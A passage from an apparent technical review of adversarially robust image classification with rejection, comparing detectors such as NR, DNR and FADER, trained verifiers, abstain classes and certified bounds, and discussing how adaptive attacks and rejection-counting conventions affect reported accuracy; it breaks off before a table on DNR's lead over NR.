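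In the earlier split, the system classifies 88 of 100 clean images correctly, rejects 10 and gets 2 wrong. If an attack gets it to accept a wrong label for 30 of them (the 2 wrong ones, 5 of the 10 rejected ones and 23 of the 88 correct ones), the rule of Sotgiu and colleagues gives an accuracy under attack of 70%. The robust accuracy with detection is 65%, because it does not count the other 5 images that the system rejects when clean as successes. If the attacker may also leave an image unchanged, the gap between the two measures cannot exceed the false rejection rate. At a 10% quota, published accuracies under attack could therefore be up to ten points too high by Tramèr's standard.

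Many detector papers report only how often the detector flags clean inputs and how often it misses attacks. Tramèr converts these figures with a simple bound:

robust risk with detection ≤ false rejection rate + rate of missed attacks + error rate on clean inputs

Raghuram and colleagues' detector, for example, missed at most 19% of attacks on CIFAR-10 while rejecting at most 20% of clean images, with a clean error rate of 5%. These rates add up to 44%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 56% if the attacks in the test were the worst possible. The bound is pessimistic because it can count one image several times. Results reported only as the area under the ROC curve cannot be converted this way, because that area isn't measured at a particular threshold. Tramèr needed a common measure to prove that robust detection and robust classification are closely related problems.

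### Should rejecting a tiny change be free?

Under Tramèr's measure, a system has to classify the clean image but is not penalized for rejecting the same image after even the slightest change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* argues that this is too lenient. If a self-driving car rejects a barely altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over, although the system could have read the sign. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service could cause such rejections with almost invisible changes.

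The paper's main example is CCAT, which trains a network to have low confidence on attacked images and rejects inputs on which its confidence is low. On handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected at least one version changed by no more than 0.02.

To measure this, the paper gives each rejection a cost that depends on the size r of the perturbation and never increases with r. A step cost is 1 for perturbations up to a chosen fraction of the budget and 0 beyond it. A ramp cost is

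(1 − r/ε)^t

where t is here a number that sets how quickly the cost falls. With t = 2, rejecting an image changed by a quarter of the budget costs 0.75², or about 0.56. Accepting a wrong label always costs 1. The total robust loss takes the most expensive outcome the attacker can cause for each image and averages over all images.

The table gives this loss (lower is better) for three methods on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3. "Consistency check" is the paper's own method, which rejects an image if a short attack can change its label. It uses the same kind of adversarially trained network as the confidence threshold listed above it.

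| Method | Only clean rejections cost | Step at 5% of ε | Step at 10% of ε | Ramp, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| Consistency check | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.130 |

CCAT's loss rises from moderate to the maximum when small perturbations count. The choice of cost also reverses the ranking of the other two methods. The consistency check tends to reject large perturbations, and these rejections count under the ramp cost but not under the step costs.

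Since the right cost varies by application, the paper recommends reporting a curve. For each fraction q between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of images that the system classifies correctly under every change up to qε and either classifies correctly or rejects under every change up to ε. At q = 0 this is Tramèr's robust accuracy with detection, and at q = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy, with no credit for rejections. Readers can use the curve to compute the loss for any smoothly decreasing cost that runs from 1 to 0 over the budget. For a ramp with t = 1, this loss is one minus the curve's average height.

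A system can in principle label images with small changes and reject images with large ones. Suppose every clean image is at least 0.75ε from the boundary between two classes and the system rejects anything within 0.25ε of the boundary. A change of less than 0.5ε leaves the image outside the rejection zone, and the system labels it correctly. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker would have to move the image across the boundary and out of the zone on the other side, which takes a change of more than ε.

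Layer detectors might do badly on this measure. When rejections count as successes, these detectors gain accuracy by rejecting slightly altered images that land in blind spots, but stratified costs would penalize those rejections. How much this matters depends on what follows a rejection. Not penalizing them seems reasonable if the iCub only has to ask someone to name an object, but not for a car in traffic.

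### Rejecting attacks or rejecting errors

Pang and colleagues argue that a system should reject inputs it is likely to misclassify, whether the cause is an attack, noise or an ordinary hard image. They question whether it should reject an input just because it is adversarial. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers label more than half of adversarial inputs correctly, and rejecting those inputs discards correct answers.

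They estimate how much such a rule could gain by using the network's probability for the true class. A deployed system can't know this probability, so a rule based on it is only an ideal. They set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified inputs. For an adversarially trained network under a ten-step attack, accuracy was 53.58% with no rejections, 57.23% on the inputs a confidence threshold accepted, and 88.75% on those the ideal rule accepted. A standard network classified 0.22% of attacked images correctly, and a confidence threshold lowered this to 0.18%.

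The ideal rule works because, when the network gives its top class a probability above 1/2, the true class has a probability above 1/2 if the top class is correct and below 1/2 if it is wrong. Pang and colleagues prove a similar separation for their learned estimate of the true class's probability, provided that the estimate's error stays within a bound at the inputs being compared. Attackers have an incentive to look for inputs where the error exceeds that bound.

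The argument is weaker for an undefended classifier under strong attack. If the classifier gets 99.78% of attacked images wrong, rejecting attacks and rejecting errors are nearly the same task. The two tasks differ more at small perturbation budgets, where the classifier still labels many altered images correctly and a detector that reacts to anything unusual will reject such images.

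## Training the detector, the combiner and the rejection class

The owner of a system can change the rejection threshold θ in seconds, but changing the scores it applies to requires retraining part of the system. NR, DNR and FADER require training only the detectors and the combiner. Other methods require training a second network to check the classifier, or retraining the classifier with a rejection class among its outputs.

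| | Attached detectors | Separate verifier | Built-in rejection class |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training changes | layer detectors and combiner | a second network | the classifier itself |
| Attacks in training | none | aimed at classifier and verifier | aimed at classes and rejection class |
| Classifier's predictions | unchanged | unchanged | changed |
| Extra work per input | comparisons with prototypes | a second full network | almost none |
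| Rejection rule | one constant θ | one threshold per predicted class | a learned score |

### Replacing support vectors with trainable prototypes

FADER replaces the RBF machines in NR and DNR with RBF networks, which use almost the same formula to score a representation z:

s(z) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − pᵢ‖²)

An RBF network's formula differs from a support vector machine's only in giving each prototype pᵢ its own γᵢ instead of one shared γ, but its training adjusts more. In a support vector machine, every prototype is the representation of an actual training image and the designer chooses γ beforehand, so training sets only the weights wᵢ and the constant b. Training an RBF network also moves each prototype and sets its γᵢ.

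Before training an RBF network, the designer chooses how many prototypes its sum will include. Gradient descent then optimizes their positions, widths and weights. In a support vector machine, the number is a result of training, because the model keeps every training image that ends up with a nonzero weight.

A few prototypes can be enough because they no longer have to coincide with images, so one can sit in the middle of a cluster and cover all of it. A smaller γ widens a prototype's reach. At distance 3, its exponential is almost zero with γ = 1 but 0.41 with γ = 0.1. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, Crecchi and colleagues needed 34 support vectors but only three RBF units, one per class.

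The extra freedom makes training harder. Training an RBF network can end in a local solution that is worse than the best one, which cannot happen with a support vector machine whose settings are fixed. The RBF network also has far more parameters to fit. On CIFAR-10, the fast version of DNR has 500 prototypes at the earliest layer it inspects, each with 4,096 coordinates, so training must fit about two million coordinates from 10,000 images.

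Gradient descent could also train the layer detectors and the combiner together. DNR trains them separately, using stacked generalization. Crecchi and colleagues consider separate training a weakness of the older defenses, but they don't compare it with joint training, so their results don't show how much joint training helps.

Neither version trains on attacks. The researchers chose network sizes to remove as many prototypes as possible while keeping similar accuracy on clean test images, so they didn't use robustness to choose the sizes either.

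### What the smaller detectors save

The table compares the original detectors with the fast versions, which use RBF networks. ImageNet10 consists of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and its classifier is the existing AlexNet network. Times are for 5,000 images.

| Data | Detector | Prototypes | Memory | Time | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NR | 736 | 188 KB | 0.67 s | 0.984 |
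| | fast NR | 10 | 3 KB | 0.57 s | 0.985 |
| | DNR | 14,567 | 43 MB | 5.28 s | 0.961 |
| | fast DNR | 560 | 4 MB | 2.05 s | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | NR | 5,257 | 22 MB | 2.58 s | 0.915 |
| | fast NR | 100 | 410 KB | 1.26 s | 0.911 |
| | DNR | 25,555 | 311 MB | 16.93 s | 0.913 |
| | fast DNR | 1,000 | 22 MB | 4.89 s | 0.892 |
| ImageNet10 | NR | 4,103 | 134 MB | 20.54 s | 0.894 |
| | fast NR | 50 | 2 MB | 15.84 s | 0.882 |
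| | DNR | 18,957 | 571 MB | 73.34 s | 0.894 |
| | fast DNR | 550 | 16 MB | 50.07 s | 0.874 |

Several of these figures correct the published ones. Crecchi and colleagues report 11,527 prototypes for DNR on MNIST, which leaves out two of the three layer detectors, and 14,854 on ImageNet10, which leaves out one. With every layer included, fast DNR has 26 times fewer prototypes on MNIST, not 20, and 34 times fewer on ImageNet10, not 27. Their CIFAR-10 total is correct, but it gives 26 times fewer, not 28. The paper also lists 6 MB for fast DNR on ImageNet10, but its layer detectors hold 500 prototypes of 4,096 numbers each, which take about 16 MB at the paper's 8 bytes per number.

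Memory doesn't always fall as much as the number of prototypes. On CIFAR-10, DNR's memory falls by a factor of 14, from 311 MB to 22 MB. The combiner accounts for 10,000 of the original prototypes, but removing nearly all of them saves little memory because each has only 30 numbers, and together they take 2.4 MB.

The time savings are smaller still. Fast DNR is 3.46 times as fast as DNR on CIFAR-10, 2.57 times on MNIST and 1.46 times on ImageNet10. This may be because the software runs the whole network again for each inspected layer. The undefended network takes 15.45 seconds on ImageNet10, so three runs would take 46 of fast DNR's 50 seconds. Three runs would also account for most of its time on the other two sets. If so, sharing one run among the layers would cut the ImageNet10 time to about 19 seconds.

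Fast NR inspects a single layer and takes only 2% to 4% more time than the undefended network. For an owner with limited hardware, this small overhead may matter more than the larger time reduction in DNR, because even fast DNR is several times slower than the undefended network on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The fast versions lose 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet10, but gain some on MNIST. Fast DNR was also somewhat easier to attack than DNR on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

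### A verifier trained against attacks on itself

A detector trained only on ordinary images encounters no inputs designed to fool it during training. In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a copy of the classifier, called the verifier, on such inputs so that it can check the original.

Training uses activation signatures, which describe the activations that real images of each class typically produce in the classifier. To build the signature for "dog", the researchers compare real dog images with attacked images that the classifier labels as dogs. They select up to 256 late-layer activations that best separate the two groups, and record each activation's typical value and spread among the real dog images.

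For every training image x of class y, an attack then picks a wrong class r and looks for an altered image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

−log f_r(x′) + log g_y(x′) + 0.05·G(x′, r)

Here f_r is the classifier's probability for the wrong class r, and g_y is the verifier's probability for the right class y. The penalty G is large when the activations do not match the signature of r or match another class's signature better. A successful x′ therefore makes the classifier predict r, makes the verifier assign a low probability to y, and produces activations like those of a real member of r. The attack takes seven steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

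Apart from a slight smoothing of the labels, the verifier trains to minimize

−log g_y(x) − 1.5·log g_y(x′) + 0.5·D(x)

where D(x) measures how far its probabilities on the clean image differ from the classifier's. The verifier thus learns to give the original label to both versions while staying close to the classifier on clean images.

The finished system no longer uses the signatures. It outputs the classifier's class t unless the verifier's probability for t is below the threshold for that class, in which case it rejects the image. Each class's threshold is set so that about 95% of clean calibration images with that predicted label pass. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 for "truck" and 0.3 for "cat", and the verifier gives the predicted class a probability of 0.45, the system would reject an image classified as "truck" but accept one classified as "cat".

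The training attack does not quite match this rule. It only has to make the verifier miss the right class, while a real attacker needs the verifier to support the same wrong class as the classifier. If the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier predicts "frog", the system would normally reject the image. Some of the training therefore corrects errors that the gate would catch anyway.

The method requires a second full network during both training and use. Each training update takes seven attack steps through both networks. The researchers reserve 30% of the labeled training images for choosing the best version of the verifier and setting thresholds, so the classifier trains on only 70%.

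They tested the verifier on images that fooled the classifier, made with attacks also designed to get past the verifier. The table gives the percentage of these images that the verifier accepted, at thresholds that rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean images. STL-10 is another set of photographs with ten classes.

| Data | PGD (ℓ∞) | APGD (ℓ∞) | AutoAttack, then PGD (ℓ∞) | Carlini–Wagner style (ℓ2) |
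|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 37.6 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the only attack used in training, and APGD is a version of it that adjusts its own step size. The similar results for all three ℓ∞ attacks suggest that the verifier did not merely learn to recognize the attack it trained on.

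More than half of the successful ℓ∞ attacks still got through, but the four baseline detectors did much worse. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked these detectors through their own scores: the highest softmax probability, an energy score computed from all the logits, a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on activations. Each accepted 97% to 100% of the attacked images on every data set.

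Almost all of the verifier's advantage came from training against attacks. Without this training, the share of accepted attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%, about the same as for the baselines, so a second network gives little protection by itself.

The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection worse. The verifier accepted 57.2% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with the signatures and 51.1% without them. Requiring the attack to imitate a signature may have made the verifier's worst errors harder to find and so given the verifier easier examples to train on.

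The ℓ2 results partly reflect the size of the budget, since an ℓ2 limit of 3.0 is looser than a limit of 8/255 per value on the small CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. STL-10 images are 96 × 96 pixels, or 27,648 values. If the experiments used them at that size, changing every value by 8/255 would give an ℓ2 distance of 5.2, well above 3.0. The ℓ2 limit would then be the tighter one by this measure, which could explain why the ℓ2 attack does worse on STL-10.

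### A rejection class inside the network

Researchers had already tried training the classifier and the rejection decision together. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) add a rejection class, which they call an abstain class, to the network's outputs. Ordinary adversarial training penalizes the network unless it labels an attacked image correctly, but their losses also allow it to reject the image.

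Let p be the network's probability for the right class and q its probability for the rejection class. On clean images, the loss is the usual −log p, so rejecting a clean image is costly. On attacked images, they try two losses:

sum loss = −log(p + q)

product loss = (−log p) × (−log q)

A weight λ sets how much attacked images count relative to clean ones, and a further term discourages scores that change sharply with small pixel changes. The attack used in training has to raise the score of a wrong class above those of both the right class and the rejection class. Maximizing the loss directly often failed because its gradient was of little use to the attack, so the researchers used other attack objectives. They switched between these at random because a network trained against one tended to be weak against another.

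For comparison, they built a system with a single constant threshold, m. It takes an adversarially trained classifier and rejects any input within distance m of the boundary between classes. To check whether an input is that close, the system runs an attack on it, as the consistency check in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* later did.

A theorem describes what this rule gains and loses. Let F(u) be the share of clean images whose distance to the boundary is less than u, with distances counted as negative for misclassified images. Then

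error on clean images = F(m)

error under attack ≤ F(ε − m)

where rejections count as errors only on clean images. An attack of size ε can move an image by at most ε, and it has to end at least m beyond the boundary for the system to accept the wrong label. Only images that start within ε − m of the boundary are therefore at risk.

The CIFAR-10 results fit the theorem. With ε = 8/255 and m = 4/255, both formulas use F(4/255). The clean error was 37.1%, so the error under attack should be at most about 37.1%. The measured error under attack was 29.2%.

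The table compares this baseline with networks trained with the product loss. The last column gives the percentage of test images for which an attack made the system accept a wrong label.

| System on CIFAR-10 | Clean, right | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Fooled by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 77.1 | 0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Constant distance, 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Rejection class, λ = 1/2 | 64.4 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
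| Constant distance, 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| Rejection class, λ = 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

Learning the rejection class gave a modest gain on CIFAR-10, where the network at λ = 1/2 was slightly better than the nearest baseline on both clean and attacked images. The comparison favors the baseline, because the trained networks faced six attacks and the baseline only one. On MNIST, the rejection class more than halved the error under attack at the same error on clean images. The system also runs much faster because it does not have to attack every input before deciding.

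In both designs, strong protection required rejecting a third to a half of clean images, far more than the 10% quota used for DNR. But the networks with a rejection class rarely misclassified the clean images they accepted. Most also rejected nearly all images of pure noise, although they had not been trained on noise, but one network with a low λ rejected none.

### From attacks to guarantees

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, trained a classifier with a rejection class that comes with a proof covering every attack within the budget. They used interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value when every pixel can change by up to ε. For example, if a unit computes 2u − v, where u is between 0.4 and 0.6 and v is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1.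 Repeating this for each layer gives bounds on the final scores.

An image is safe from a wrong class k if, for every permitted change, either the right class or the rejection class scores higher than k. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe the training loss as a sum of three parts:

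(right class under attack) + λ₁·(right class or rejection under attack) + λ₂·(right class on clean images)

The part that accepts a rejection uses whichever of the two answers has the lower loss:

minimum loss = min(−log p, −log q)

It differs from Laidlaw and Feizi's losses mainly when the network is undecided. The table gives the losses for three possible outputs on an attacked image, with all remaining probability on one wrong class.

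| p | q | Wrong class | Decision | Ordinary loss | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | reject | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | wrong class | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | wrong class | 3.00 | 2.30 | 8.97 | 3.00 |

In the second row, the network outputs the wrong class, but the sum loss is still fairly low because it adds two probabilities that are each lower than the wrong class's. The minimum loss is higher because neither probability is large by itself.

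None of these three losses depends on how much the image was changed, so a network could learn to reject images that it could easily have labeled. The objection in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* therefore applies to all three.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could make the system accept a wrong label for at most 63.63% of CIFAR-10 test images. This was lower than the same kind of bound for a network without a rejection class, but the network's error on clean images was 55.6%.

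### Why several rejection classes can collapse into one

Attacked images can differ from real ones in several ways, and a single rejection class may not cover them all. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this with single-number inputs. A third are real and cluster around 0, while the rest are attacks that cluster around −10 and 10. Each class's score is a linear function of the input x.

With one rejection class, the system can only reject everything on one side of a cutoff. A cutoff at 5 catches the attacks near 10 but accepts those near −10, for an error rate of about 34%. Rejecting every input would do just as well. With two rejection classes, the scores could be

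real = 5, rejection 1 = x, rejection 2 = −x

The system then rejects anything above 5 or below −5, and the error rate falls to about 0.5%.

Training may not find this solution. Suppose both rejection scores start close to x. Both then catch the attacks near 10 but miss those near −10. A small change to either score does not help with the missed attacks, because the score would have to slope the other way to catch them. Gradient descent can therefore stop with two rejection classes that catch the same attacks. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy.

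The same thing happened on CIFAR-10. With a small network, results improved as the number of rejection classes rose from one to four, and then became worse. With ten, they were worse than with one.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss. The proof for each image assigns weights to the right class and the rejection classes, according to how much each contributes to outscoring a wrong class. The penalty grows if a rejection class's average weight over a batch of images falls below a set minimum. With the penalty, any number of rejection classes from four to ten gave results close to the best obtained without it. The researchers recommend using as many rejection classes as ordinary classes, which avoids a search for the best number.

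In the c+1 format, the last score is the highest of the rejection classes' scores. A network could compute this maximum in an extra layer and so have a single rejection class without changing any decision. But the interval bounds become looser with every layer, so the proof covers fewer images. In a small example with 400 points, the version with two rejection classes failed to verify 13 points, while the equivalent version with an extra layer failed to verify 21.

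Using several rejection classes moderately improved results on larger CIFAR-10 networks. The table lists errors in percent. "Tighter proof" refers to β-CROWN, a slower method that gives more exact bounds.

| Budget | Rejection classes | Clean error | Proven bound on error under attack | With tighter proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | one | 55.60 | 63.63 | – |
| 8/255 | several | 56.72 | 61.45 | 57.55 |
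| 16/255 | one | 66.37 | 67.92 | – |
| 16/255 | several | 66.25 | 64.57 | 62.81 |

The fair comparison is between the two bounds proven with the same method, which differ by 2.2 points at the smaller budget and 3.4 at the larger one. The difference between the single class's bound and the last column reflects both the extra classes and the better proof.

At 16/255, the error under attack can be lower than the clean error because only the clean column counts rejections as errors.

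This kind of training takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained for 3,200 passes over the training set, and every step required computing bounds for the whole network. For FADER, Crecchi and colleagues trained only small RBF networks, for 250 passes over 10,000 images.

### When a constant threshold is enough

Any learned rejection score is equivalent to a constant threshold on adjusted class scores. Suppose the class scores are s₁(x) to s_c(x), the learned rejection score is r(x), and the system rejects when r(x) is the highest. Subtracting r(x) from every score does not change which one is highest, and it makes the rejection score zero. The system therefore rejects exactly when every adjusted class score sᵢ(x) − r(x) is below zero.

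The difference between a constant θ and a learned rejection score matters when the class scores are already fixed. A constant θ is compared only with the highest class score, so the system accepts or rejects any two inputs with the same highest score together. Suppose a blurred but genuine photograph of a cat and an attacked image both have a highest score of 0.6. With θ at 0.5 the system accepts both, and with θ at 0.7 it rejects both. A learned score can use other features of the two images to reject only the attack. It can also accept an input whose highest score is 0.5 and reject one whose highest score is 0.7.

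Laidlaw and Feizi suggest three reasons why such flexibility might have helped their networks. The safe distance from a boundary may vary between regions of the input space. A boundary can also be simpler if the network may reject the inputs between two classes instead of separating the classes exactly. Finally, some inputs are far from every boundary but unlike any training image, and these should be rejected too.

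Per-class thresholds, as in *Learning to Verify*, are a compromise. They account for a score of 0.45 meaning different things for cats and trucks, but they still treat two inputs alike if the classifier labels both as cats and their scores are the same.

A constant threshold θ is enough when every input the system should reject scores lower than every input it should accept. Chow's rule with known class probabilities is the ideal case. Franc and Paplham point out that the rule's decision does not depend on how common the input is, so a rare kind of image needs no special threshold.

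Training a separate rejection function becomes more attractive when the probabilities are unknown. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes this approach as choosing a pair of functions, one to classify and one to reject. The pair should make few errors on the inputs it accepts and accept as many as possible.

A constant θ works for RBF detectors unless an attack moves an input's representation into the middle of a wrong class. A learned score that uses the same representation does no better on such inputs.

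An attacker can also lower a learned rejection score, whereas a constant θ forces the attacker to raise a wrong class's score above it. If a wrong class scores 4 and the rejection class scores 5, an attack can succeed by pushing the rejection score below 4 without changing the class score. Training therefore has to include attacks on the rejection class, or bounds that cover them.

A constant is also easier to adjust, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi trained a new network for each value of λ. An owner could instead add a constant to the learned rejection score, but the network was not trained for that setting, and the owner would have to redo any proof about its decisions.

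Recent work has returned to constant thresholds, but on scores that the network learns for the purpose. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, train a network to output an amount of evidence eⱼ for each class. With c classes and total evidence E, the probability of class j is

(eⱼ + 1) / (E + c)

With ten classes and one unit of evidence for "cat", the cat's probability is 2/11, or 0.18. With 90 units, it is 0.91. The system rejects an input when the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, exceeds a fixed threshold. The probabilities are nearly even when there is little evidence for any class or strong evidence for several classes at once.

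Training fits the evidence to clean labels and penalizes differences in evidence between each clean image and an attacked version. The attack searches for the image change that most distorts the evidence, whether or not it changes the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, this method gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty estimates than earlier adversarial training methods.

Sournac and colleagues also found that several of those earlier methods made networks more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their own errors as uncertain. This can cancel the gain in accuracy once a system rejects inputs. For example, if one network labels 50 of 100 attacked images correctly and its 30 most uncertain answers are all wrong, rejecting those 30 leaves 50 correct answers out of 70, or 71%. If another network labels 55 correctly but its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors, rejecting its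 30 most uncertain answers leaves about 38 or 39 correct out of 70, or 55%.

Retraining a classifier can therefore make an old threshold useless, even if the classifier improves. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) describes this problem in a classifier that learns continuously and stores each category as a box in the input space. A threshold on how well an input matches its box worked on the original model but could fail after adversarial training, because a better match no longer necessarily meant that the label was more likely to be correct. After retraining, the owner has to check whether the score still separates right answers from wrong ones, because resetting θ to restore the old false rejection rate would not fix a score that no longer does.

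## Robustness measured with attacks aimed at the whole system

The result of testing a detector can reverse depending on how much the attacker knows about it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a static adversary, who attacks the classifier without knowing about the defense, from an adaptive adversary, who designs the attack around it. One defense tested in the paper, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on an image and on simplified copies of it, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Against a static adversary, a version that compares the image with a smoothed copy had a detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. An adaptive attack on a fuller version, which also checks a copy with fewer color levels, succeeded on every image tried from both data sets.

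### Why attacking the classifier alone is not enough

An attack on the undefended classifier raises a wrong class's score in y without using the detector output o. In the running example, such an attack turned an image of A into one with y = (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) and o = (0.35, 0.35, 0.15). The classifier predicts B with high confidence, but no detector score exceeds θ = 0.45, so the system rejects the image, which the test counts as a success for the defense. Another change of the same size might have produced o = (0.20, 0.50, 0.15), which the system would accept as B. The attack does not search for that change, because both images fool the classifier.

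Sotgiu and colleagues expected attacks that don't take the defense into account to get past DNR only rarely, and considered tests based on them far too optimistic. In an extreme case that Crecchi and colleagues saw on MNIST, the accuracy of NR, DNR and fast NR under such attacks rose again at the largest perturbation budgets, along with the rejection rate. The larger changes had moved the images far from all the training data, where the detectors reject everything.

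### An objective that ignores the rejection class

The adaptive attacks on NR, DNR and FADER all use the same objective. It is based on the system's final class scores, so it takes the layer detectors and the combiner into account. For an image x with true class t, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ within the budget ε that makes the following difference as small as possible:

Ω(x′) = s_t(x′) − max over j ≠ t of s_j(x′)

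Here j runs over the ordinary classes only. Minimizing Ω lowers the true class's score and raises that of the strongest wrong class.

If j could also be the rejection class, the first image above would have Ω = 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10 and would look like a successful attack, although the system rejects it. When j excludes the rejection class, the first image has Ω = 0.35 − 0.35 = 0 and the second has Ω = 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, so the attacker prefers the second image, which the system accepts.

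The attacker also continues the attack after the label changes, to make the wrong class's score as high as the budget allows. An image just across the boundary between classes A and B may be far from the prototypes of both, and the system would then reject it because both scores are low.

An attacker who minimizes Ω alone could still replace an accepted image with a rejected one. For example, an image with o = (0.05, 0.40, 0.10) has Ω = −0.35, which is lower than −0.30, but the system rejects it because 0.40 is below the threshold. As with any particular attack, the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the system's accuracy against the best possible attack.

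RBF detectors also make these attacks harder, because the attacks follow the slope of the objective and RBF scores hardly change far from the prototypes. For a single exponential with γ = 1, the slope is 0.74 at distance 1 but only 0.0007 at distance 3. Lowering γ to 0.1 raises the slope at distance 3 to 0.24. Crecchi and colleagues found that attacks on DNR often got stuck inside the rejection region, where the slope was close to zero. They therefore used an attack that varies its step length, since longer steps can cross flat areas.

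### Accuracy as the budget grows

Accuracy at one budget can be misleading, so both research groups plot security evaluation curves, which show accuracy under attack as the budget ε increases, with a new attack at each value. The curves extend to an ℓ2 budget of 5 for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10. The more slowly a curve falls, the more robust the system.

Every curve should eventually reach zero, because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the input with a genuine image of another class. Suppose a truck and a frog from CIFAR-10, each an image of 3072 values, have a root-mean-square difference of 0.25. The ℓ2 distance between them is then 0.25 × √3072, or about 13.9, so a budget of 14 would be enough to replace one with the other.

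If accuracy stays above zero at very large perturbation budgets, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist, and its results at smaller budgets are suspect too. Even if accuracy reaches zero at ε = 2, the accuracy measured at ε = 0.2 may still be too high.

The curve should not rise either, apart from the jump just above ε = 0 caused by how the tests count rejections. An attacker allowed to make a change of size 1 can also make one of size 0.5, so a larger budget cannot help the defense if the attack is good enough. The rise on MNIST therefore came from a weakness in the attack.

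Sotgiu and colleagues would call a defense robust enough if breaking it takes changes so large that they may alter what the image shows.

### NR, DNR and FADER under attack

Crecchi and colleagues tested the systems on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet10 with an attacker who knew the whole defense. Each run used 10,000 images to train the detectors and 1,000 test images (500 for ImageNet10), and they averaged their security evaluations over five runs. NR inspected one layer and DNR inspected three. The first DNR experiments used the same design on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

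The table gives accuracy at one ℓ2 budget per data set. Each data set has one row for the attack with variable steps and one for standard projected gradient descent.

| Data and budget | Attack | Undefended | NR | Fast NR | DNR | Fast DNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1.5 | variable steps | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| | standard | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | variable steps | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
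| | standard | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet10, ε = 1.0 | variable steps | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | standard | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Under the variable-step attack, DNR was the most accurate system on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tied with its fast version on ImageNet10. On CIFAR-10 the differences were modest, with accuracies of 0.42 for the undefended network, 0.46 for NR and 0.53 for DNR.

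Two of the three budgets are very small. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 change of 0.2 spread evenly over an image shifts each value by 0.9 of a brightness step, on a scale of 255 steps. On ImageNet10, whose images are 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 shifts each value by about 0.7 of a step. The MNIST budget is larger, at about 14 steps per pixel.

Small gains also depend heavily on how the test counts rejections, since up to ten points of a detector's accuracy could come from images that it would reject even without an attack. Such rejections could account for all of NR's 4-point lead over the undefended network on CIFAR-10, but not for all of its 40-point lead on MNIST.

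Neither attack was stronger against every system. On CIFAR-10, standard projected gradient descent was stronger against every system except DNR. The lower figure for each system is 0.38 for the undefended network, 0.43 for NR, 0.40 for both fast versions and 0.53 for DNR. By this measure, fast DNR is only two points better than no defense.

The standard attack made DNR look far more robust than it was. DNR's accuracy was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on MNIST under that attack, but 0.53 and 0.71 under the variable-step attack.

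Flat regions in the combiner's scores could explain much of this. The standard attack overestimated DNR's accuracy by 29 points on MNIST and 42 points on CIFAR-10, where the combiner used γ = 1, but by only 3 points on ImageNet10, where it used γ = 0.1. However, γ cannot be the whole explanation, because the standard attack also overestimated NR's accuracy on MNIST by 22 points, where NR used γ = 0.01.

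### What the trained combiner adds

Comparing DNR with NR, where σ is the identity, gives some idea of how much a trained combiner helps. The table shows DNR's lead over NR, in percentage points, under the variable-step attack.

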